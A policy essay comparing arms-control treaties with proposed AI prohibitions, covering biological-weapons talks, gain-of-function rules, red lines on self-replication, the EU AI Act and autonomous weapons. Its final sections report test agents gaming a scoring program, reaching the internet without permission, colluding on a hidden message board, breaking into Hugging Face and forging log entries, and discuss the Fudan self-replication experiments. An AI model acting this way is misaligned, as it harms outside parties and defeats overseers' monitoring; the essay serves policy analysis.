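Other disputes concerned purpose. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted exporters to license biological equipment whenever the receiving state promised to use it only for permitted purposes. Western governments put little trust in such a promise from a country they suspected of making weapons. To refuse a sale under this proposal, they would have had to persuade a panel of experts, probably by revealing intelligence sources.

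The Western group was divided too. The European Union wanted to copy the chemical treaty's declarations and inspections. Many American officials thought the comparison misleading, because a biological weapons programme could fit into one room and use ordinary equipment. Ambassador Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, later called the chemical treaty an "albatross" for the talks (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

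The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a 210-page compromise on 30 March 2001. It defined a biological weapon by repeating Article I word for word, and Russia complained that this did not meet the mandate. On 25 July the United States withdrew its support, and the talks collapsed.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because Russia, China, Iran and others were demanding changes that Western governments could not accept. This claim cannot be tested, and it helps excuse the country that walked out. Rissanen, in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported at the time that the previous session had ended in May with applause and some sense of accomplishment. A Russian paper published by UNODA (2021) accurately attributes the failure to disagreement over certain elements of the mandate, but omits whose elements they were.

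### The working group in December 2026

A proposal to the treaty's 2022 review conference still called for new talks on a binding protocol with lists of microbes, toxins and specialised equipment (United Nations, 2022). The conference instead created a working group on seven subjects, including verification. The group must report to the next review conference in 2027.

The group had one week of negotiations left when its ninth session ended in August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because no country is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording on whether any verification measures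 would be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that access to biological materials and equipment also remained in dispute.

The draft would set up permanent arrangements for scientific advice and international cooperation, but it would only start another round of discussion on verification. Delegates borrowed words from Article I to settle part of the disagreement over what that discussion should cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement.

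The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that artificial intelligence was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Dangerous agents or dangerous experiments

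Governments also regulate biologists who have no hostile purpose. A researcher trying to prevent a pandemic might create a dangerous virus, accidentally let it escape, or publish a method that someone else misuses. This work would pass a purpose test, so regulators have had to choose between listing dangerous agents and listing dangerous experiments.

The United States began by regulating particular agents. Since the 1990s it has kept a list of "select agents", such as the microbes that cause anthrax and plague, and laboratories that hold them must register and follow security rules. These rules are easy to apply, because a laboratory manager can easily tell whether a freezer contains anthrax. But they cover even routine work on the listed microbes and do not cover alarming work on others. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed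 even vaccinated animals. Mousepox does not infect people, so it was not an obvious candidate for such a list, but the result suggested that someone might do the same to a human virus.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed to look at the experiment instead. Its report named seven kinds that deserve review before they begin. These are experiments that would:

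- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one dangerous
- make it spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape detection
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The mousepox experiment would have been on this list if the researchers had foreseen its result, but they did not. The main weakness of regulating experiments by their results is that a reviewer has to predict the outcome of work meant to discover something unknown. The categories are also broad enough to cover routine work, such as growing drug-resistant bacteria to find out which treatments will fail.

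American policy has since combined the two approaches in different ways.

| Rule | Agents covered | Experiments covered |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Listed agents | Any work with them |
| Fink report, 2004 | Any | Seven kinds |
| Federal policy, 2012 | 15 listed agents | Seven kinds |
| Federal policy, 2024, first category | A much longer list | Nine kinds |
| Federal policy, 2024, second category | Any that could become a pandemic threat | Four kinds |
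| Executive order, May 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven kinds, if they could have significant consequences for society |

The 2012 policy applied only to research that involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment. This kept the number of reviews small, but it would have left out work on mousepox. The 2024 policy kept a two-part test for its first category and added a second category for work that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, even if they started with something harmless.

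That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace or revise it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defines this research by the outcomes it seeks or achieves and does not list agents. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, asked scientists to identify affected projects and suspended dozens that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The September deadline passed without a new policy.

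Under the earlier policies, a committee reviewed projects that matched the description and could approve them with precautions. The order could stop such projects, so a scientist studying drug-resistant tuberculosis has a strong reason to argue about definitions. Lists of experiments seem better suited to selecting work for review, which is how the chemical treaty uses its schedules.

### A model held for every purpose

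A purpose test already applies to some uses of AI. A government that used a chatbot to help design a nerve agent for war would be developing a chemical weapon, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the same act a crime for their citizens. The test's implications for the company that made the chatbot are much less clear.

A rule copied directly from Article II would ban powerful models except where their developers intend them for permitted purposes. Almost every developer would meet that test, because it intends its model for office work, programming, medicine and other commercial uses. A test based on whether a model could serve a hostile purpose would instead ban almost every powerful model. Thiodiglycol avoids this problem because a drum used to make ink cannot also be used to make mustard gas, and an inspector can track each drum. One copy of a model can help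 a chemistry student and a poisoner at the same time.

Quantity does not help much either in judging a general-purpose model's purpose, because no number of copies is too many for peaceful use and a single copy can do harm. Five tonnes of nerve agent, by contrast, is too much for any peaceful laboratory. The type of model is more informative. A court could infer the purpose if a company trained a model mainly on attacks against power stations, or removed a model's refusals and advertised the result to criminals. But even the type might reveal little about a specialised model such as the drug discovery program MegaSyn, since researchers turned it from medicines to poisons by changing what it searched for.

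A purpose test also does not deal with systems that act against their makers' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills, which any sensible list of permitted purposes would include, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face. In this respect, an AI developer is closer to the mousepox researchers than to a state with a secret arsenal, and a regulator would have to examine the experiment and its precautions as well as its purpose.

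The chemical treaty's structure may be easier to borrow than its definition. Regulators could use compute totals and test scores as the treaty uses its schedules, to decide which developers must report and admit inspectors, without presuming that a model below the threshold is legal. A separate prohibition could cover anyone who builds or adapts a model to help make weapons. It would apply even to a small model trained on a few rented chips, just as the ban on chemical weapons applies to 500 kilograms of thiodiglycol.

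## Prohibited behaviours and uses of AI

A law can also forbid particular acts regardless of the model's size or test scores. Campaigners call such prohibitions "red lines". Some apply to people, such as a ban on governments using AI to watch their whole population. Others apply to the AI system, such as a ban on copying itself to another computer without permission. Many published red lines, though, are capability limits worded as prohibitions.

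### Three lists of red lines

Leading scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive their developers and regulators. Senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the proposal, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

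A year later, nine members of a World Economic Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published nine possible red lines in *AI red lines*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which followed in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The campaign's website gives examples of possible lines.

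The table sorts the main items by what would trigger each one.

| Proposal | Red line, in brief | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | No system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Capability |
| Beijing statement | No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own | Capability |
| Beijing statement | No system should be able to mislead its developers or regulators consistently about these dangers | Capability |
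| Beijing statement | No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | Capability, judged by its effect on users |
| Beijing statement | No system should act to increase its power unduly | Behaviour |
| World Economic Forum | A system must not copy itself, break into computers or pose as a human | Behaviour |
| Global Call | Nobody may hand nuclear launch decisions to AI | Use |
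| Global Call | Nobody may use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use |
| Global Call | Nobody may develop or deploy a system capable of copying itself without authorisation | Capability |
| Global Call | Nobody may develop a system that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Design |

The campaign's website lists the last two items under "AI behaviors", but it explains that term as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. The Global Call's wording would therefore ban a model that could copy itself but never has, while the World Economic Forum's would allow it.

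"Able to" is also ambiguous, because it can mean skill or opportunity. A model may have the skill to copy files but run on a machine with no outside connection. If the Beijing statement means opportunity, a developer can comply by confining the model. If it means skill, the developer would have to remove much of the model's ability to program, and Moonshot's experience with hacking skills suggests that would be difficult.

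The Forum's paper sets three conditions for a workable red line: the line should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply in every country and context. The paper admits that several of its own examples fail these conditions. Whether a model has given useful advice on weapons depends on what the user already knew and intended, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. Self-replication and breaking into computers meet all three conditions better.

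The paper adds that compliance should be hard enough to require more than a filter on the model's output, so that red lines improve safety engineering. That is an unusual reason for choosing a prohibition, and making compliance harder also makes it more likely that developers will be unable to comply at all.

### An agreement by the end of 2026

The Global Call doesn't name any red lines, and the campaign says it does not focus on endorsing specific ones. Critics complained that this made the call hard to distinguish from a general request for AI regulation, and that people who wanted quite different laws could all sign it. Organisers answered that diplomats and scientists would have to negotiate the wording, that naming a red line would have lost them support, and that they were unsure which wordings would do more good than harm.

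The organisers were probably right about the signatures. But governments cannot sign a treaty against unspecified acts, so the call left the hardest part of the work, specifying those acts, to a fifteen-month period. The space missile-test pledge was much easier to put to a vote because it named one act.

The campaign had hoped that countries would endorse the first red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in July would summarise a clear set. It hoped a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would then open negotiations by December. The campaign's own account of progress up to mid-2026 lists six workshops in five countries, contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and encouraging remarks by political leaders, but no new agreement between governments on red lines.

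On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Even if Britain succeeds, the agreement will come after the campaign's deadline. Most of these subjects are also practices expected of developers rather than prohibitions.

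The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which makes these weapons look like the easiest place to start prohibiting uses of AI. But in 2025 the United States, Russia, Britain and France were among nine countries that voted against a demand for human control and oversight in a UN General Assembly committee. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour and 44 abstentions. The demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which may explain some of the opposition. If so, governments can accept a red line in one document and reject it in another because of the surrounding wording.

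### How to draft a ban on self-replication

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, compares two behaviours that might be banned, power-seeking and self-replication. Power-seeking is hard to define, because a system might gather computing power or information to finish a job its user gave it. The essay tentatively suggests forbidding actions that leave a system substantially more capable of achieving goals. Under a literal reading, that rule would stop an assistant from installing a useful program. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

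It still takes some care to write down. An illustrative clause might say:

*No developer or operator may allow an AI system to create a working copy of itself, or to cause someone else to create one, unless a responsible person has approved that copy in advance.*

The clause binds the developer and the operator, meaning whoever runs the system. The operator matters more for a model that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls the model after release and can be responsible only for its own actions before release.

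The forbidden act is making a "working copy". If this covered only exact copies, a system could evade the rule by changing a few of its parameters, so the law would have to cover models that are substantially the same. The Beijing statement goes further and includes any new system of similar or greater abilities. The clause would then also regulate automated AI research, and it is difficult to decide how much automation is too much.

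Authorisation needs the most thought. Companies routinely run thousands of copies of a model and let software start more when demand rises, so a person cannot approve each one. An engineer could instead approve copies of a certain kind, up to a stated number, on named machines and for a limited time. Without those limits, a company could approve "any copies the system considers necessary", and the rule would restrict nothing. The approver must also have the right to use the destination computer, or a criminal could authorise a model to spread through other people's machines.

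The OECD essay recommends identifying what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then using particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. The table applies this method to the clause above.

| Event | Breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software starts more copies during a busy hour | No | An engineer approved them up to a fixed number |
| An agent starts ten helpers that run the same model | Only if it exceeds what the operator approved | The limit on numbers decides |
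| An agent copies itself to a rented server to avoid being shut down | Yes | Nobody approved the copy |
| An agent tricks an employee into making the copy | Yes | The system caused it, and approval obtained by deceit should not count |
| A user tells a downloaded model to copy itself to the user's second computer | No | The user controls both machines |
| A thief steals the model | No | The system did nothing, and laws on theft apply |

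To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show that a copy ran, that the system caused this and that nobody had validly approved it. The inspector could prove the first two from computer logs. The third is hard to prove because the inspector would have to show that no valid approval exists. The law could solve this by requiring operators to keep a register of approvals and treating any copy missing from it as unapproved.

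A ban on an act that may be irreversible must also specify what a developer has to show before release. The Beijing statement puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, through experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof. The World Economic Forum paper suggests a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. For self-replication, the case could include tests of how the model behaves when it has a chance to copy itself, and evidence that the machines running it cannot send its parameters elsewhere.

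Some of these precautions could become rules in their own right. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed several. One rule would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services. Another would ban them from updating their own parameters while in use. An inspector can check compliance with such rules without predicting what the model will do. Participants also warned that a capable model might find a hidden way to access forbidden resources or persuade people to obtain them for it.

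### What the Fudan experiments showed

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had already crossed this red line. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, describes tests of two models with downloadable weights, the roughly 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

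Critics objected that the systems had followed instructions. The models' files were already on the computer, so a system only had to find them, copy them and start the program again, much as a human administrator would. It did not have to steal anything from a guarded server. The researchers also reported that a system could copy itself to avoid shutdown, but they had set it up to do so.

The experiments therefore demonstrated a capability, but they provide almost no evidence about propensity, or what a system tends to do unasked. To measure propensity, researchers would have to give the system an unrelated task, leave its files within reach, perhaps let it discover that it is about to be replaced, and count how often it copies itself. A system might copy itself in nine out of ten trials when instructed to, but in none out of a hundred without that instruction.

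The Fudan team had a good reply on capability. OpenAI and Google had given their own, stronger models the lowest risk rating for self-replication, yet weaker models could evidently do a version of it. A criminal who wants a program that spreads needs only a model that can replicate itself, because the criminal can instruct it to do so.

Whether the systems crossed a red line depends on its wording. The Global Call's later version forbids developing a system capable of copying itself without authorisation. The systems probably crossed that line, since the same commands would work whether or not anyone had approved them. They did not violate the World Economic Forum's version or the clause above, because the researchers ordered the copies and controlled the computer. Two governments that signed a treaty against "self-replication" could therefore disagree about whether the experiment violated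 it.

### Bans already in law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known list of prohibited AI practices. The original eight bans have applied since February 2025.

| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Only if it distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
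| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face-recognition databases from the internet or security cameras | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
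| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Allows some sorting of lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people in public by live face recognition, for policing | Allowed for certain searches, imminent threats and serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation |

All eight prohibitions in the EU AI Act concern uses of AI, so none would apply to an AI system that copied itself or broke into a computer on its own initiative. Most also depend on context, so the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but this ban does not stop it from using AI to detect anger in customers' voices. Few of the prohibitions are absolute in the sense campaigners use the word, and the Commission's explanation of them runs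 to well over a hundred pages.

Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. Some of the most prominent cases about related harms have relied on other laws. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for a face database of the kind Article 5 now bans. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, the Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations under laws on online platforms.

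That scandal also exposed a gap in the list. While negotiating the Act's 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and the EU's governments both supported banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

A narrower Texas law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or others, among other things. The EU's ban on manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its makers' aims, so it can apply to a company that meant no harm. Under the Texas law, a prosecutor has to prove the purpose, as with a small stock of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor.

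### Autonomous weapons

Governments have spent 13 years discussing a more direct limit on what machines may do, in talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The negotiators worked on defining the weapon and regulating conduct at the same time, whereas the talks on space shifted from the first to the second. According to SIPRI, their 2019 agenda already included describing the systems and "the human element in the use of lethal force".

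The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its user intends to destroy objects rather than kill.

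This definition depends on function, so nobody has to establish why a country built the weapon. It is also broad, since it would seem to include the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. The breadth does less harm than it would in a complete ban, because most of these weapons would remain legal under certain conditions. The draft bans the use of those that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as those laws require. For the rest, it asks states to:

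- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
- keep it under a responsible chain of command.

The second item restricts self-modification more carefully than the American superintelligence bill does. It allows a weapon to adjust its aim but not to change its task.

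The draft text on lethal autonomous weapons has become weaker on human control. A version from November 2024 included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2025 text says that such control is needed and that states "should" ensure it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that this does not make clear that weapons lacking such control are prohibited. It also regrets the loss of an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to those responsible for it.

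In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had by then supported using the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, and 130 that had at some point favoured a legally binding instrument. The members met again two months later to decide what to do with the text. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

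The UN meeting on killer robots ended with a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former nuclear inspection official cited in Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, pointed out that the text leaves out the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". Any instrument that results may not be binding.

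The members agreed on a description of the weapon but still could not agree to restrict it. As in the dispute over space weapons, the definition was not the main obstacle. However, a definition is easier to accept before any restrictions depend on it, and the December draft had left room to exclude some types of weapon later.

The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been much more favourable. In December 2025 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Another resolution received 163 votes in favour in autumn 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus forum, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997. Its prohibitions would be clearer, but the countries that build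 the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

### Too late, too vague or impossible to promise

A ban on behaviour may apply only after the damage has begun, as it would have in the July 2026 break-in. Supporters of red lines accept that fines and prison sentences cannot deter an irreversible loss of control. They answer that the ban should work mainly by requiring developers to prove before release that a model complies, with punishment as a fallback. This is a good answer if developers can supply the proof. Otherwise, the regulator must either block the model or wait to see what it does.

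Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the group was split on whether governments should set red lines for it.

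Part of the difficulty was defining red lines precisely. One participant, a forecasting researcher, said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract danger it is meant to prevent. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" covers the danger but could also cover a compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A ban on passing a particular test is clear but shares the weaknesses of any capability threshold. Others feared that a line would be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. A former company researcher was more favourable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

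Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and almost all favoured some such measure. The study can't show how common these opinions are. The interviewers invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used an AI model to help classify the answers. They also asked only about AI research, and defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a prohibition. A researcher who doubts that anyone can set a clear limit on gradual automation might still support a ban on unauthorised copying, which is a much more distinct act.

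The most serious difficulty is that developers cannot promise that a model will never do something prohibited. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests and the model never tries to copy itself. If real use resembles the tests, the company can be 95% confident that the model tries in fewer than about 3 in 3,000 tasks, or one in a thousand. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still try about a thousand times a day. To be equally confident that it would average less than one attempt a day, the company would need to run about three million tests without an attempt.

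Models also face harder conditions in real use than in a random sample of prompts, because people deliberately search for prompts that defeat their safeguards. The OECD essay makes this point and concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that those developers should then redesign their systems. Society likewise requires a nuclear plant's operator to demonstrate a very low chance of disaster, whether or not the operator yet knows how to build one that safe.

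This reply is consistent, but it changes what the ban does. If the law requires near-certain proof that a system won't misbehave, a rule against one behaviour becomes a ban on most of today's advanced AI, including systems that have never misbehaved. If the law accepts weaker proof, the ban becomes a test that a system can pass despite some failures. China already requires companies to show before launch that their chatbots avoid forbidden content, and a 2024 technical standard accepts a service if at least 90% of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable. A one-in-ten failure rate may be tolerable for offensive text, but not for systems escaping their developer's control.

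A regulator can reduce the problem by asking for assurances about the model's surroundings as well as the model itself. A company may be unable to prove that its model will never try to copy itself, but it can offer much better evidence that the model's computer has no connection to outside networks, that two employees must approve any transfer of the model's parameters, and that an attempt by the model to copy itself would set off an alarm. These assurances are weakest for a model that works on the open internet with its user's passwords, and they no longer hold once anyone can download the model.

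## How a breach would be detected

A precaution against a forbidden act protects people only if somebody notices when it fails. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to work out that its agents were responsible. The incident left detailed records of AI systems doing what several proposed red lines forbid, so it is a good case for examining who would hold the evidence of a breach and how soon a regulator would see it.

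### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, on tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

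The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already found the right answer by a forbidden route but believed the scoring program would check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part.

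The technical report by OpenAI describes how the incident came to light.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet | The people who later handled the security incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | Staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
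| 5 July | A second alert led staff to an internal service that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
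| 19 July | A third alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found the connection | OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts before the break-in. Staff investigated both, but seem to have treated them as faults to repair rather than as evidence of what the agents would do next.

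California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of escape for weeks and, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The technical report instead dates OpenAI's own alert to a day before the two companies compared evidence. Even by that account, Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before the alert.

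### The break-in under each kind of rule

No court has applied a compute threshold, a capability threshold or a red line to these events, so any judgement about how such rules would have worked is an inference from the published facts.

A compute threshold would probably have covered the model that led the attack. OpenAI describes it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, which is not a compute figure. But Grok 3 had passed 10²⁶ operations more than a year earlier, so a leading model of mid-2026 very probably exceeded the European threshold and probably California's as well. Whether covering the model would have prevented the attack depends on what the law requires of covered developers. A duty to publish a safety policy would have done little. The attack might have been much less likely if OpenAI had been required to isolate and monitor its tests. A threshold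 that applied only on release would have missed this model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A ban on training above 10²⁵ operations would have prevented the attack, but it would also have stopped the training of nearly every leading model.

A capability threshold could have required stronger safeguards before OpenAI ran ExploitGym, but only if it had covered work inside the company and relied on earlier evidence. OpenAI was running the test to measure how good the model was at hacking, and had switched off some safeguards so that the result would reflect the model's full ability. A rule requiring protection only after a model passed such a test would have come too late, because the test itself was the dangerous activity. The company would have had to judge the model beforehand from its behaviour in training or the abilities of similar models.

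OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, requiring automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and testing that involves software tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after studying the incident. An alert also does not stop a breach by itself, as the decision of 27 June showed. Under the new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

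In the same company's later tests, a model's propensity to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT service. A capability threshold would treat the model as equally dangerous with or without them.

A behavioural ban fits the events most closely, because the agents broke into another company's computers, which the World Economic Forum's list of red lines expressly forbids. To punish anyone, though, the law would have to identify an act by OpenAI. If developers were responsible for any break-in by their systems, OpenAI would have been in breach on 11 July, whatever precautions it had taken. A law against carelessness would focus on the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. Under a ban on letting agents out of their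 test environment, the breach would have come on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission. That was 46 days before the attack, but a regulator could have used the time only if OpenAI had recognised the breach and reported it.

California relies on two general laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. These are acts by the company, so the state does not have to treat an AI agent as a wrongdoer. Capability still matters to the argument, since California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" partly because OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own.

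California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits METR's investigators used in six days. The court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

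In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a company spokesman who objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Four non-profit groups had already sued five developers together on similar grounds. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

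### Evidence in the developer's hands

Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but nearly all the evidence of who had done it and why was on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation that the intruders wanted answers to a test. METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion. A regulator enforcing a rule that depends on motive would need the same access as METR.

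Outsiders also rely on the developer to learn how often such incidents happen. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to California's investigators. The California Attorney General accuses the company of refusing to give details of the rest, while OpenAI describes its response as extensive and transparent. OpenAI did let METR's investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted. But the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators reported that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting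 outsiders.

Logs are not fully reliable evidence, because agents may have altered them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The forgeries they found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. The researchers could not rule out more skilful forgeries. They also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

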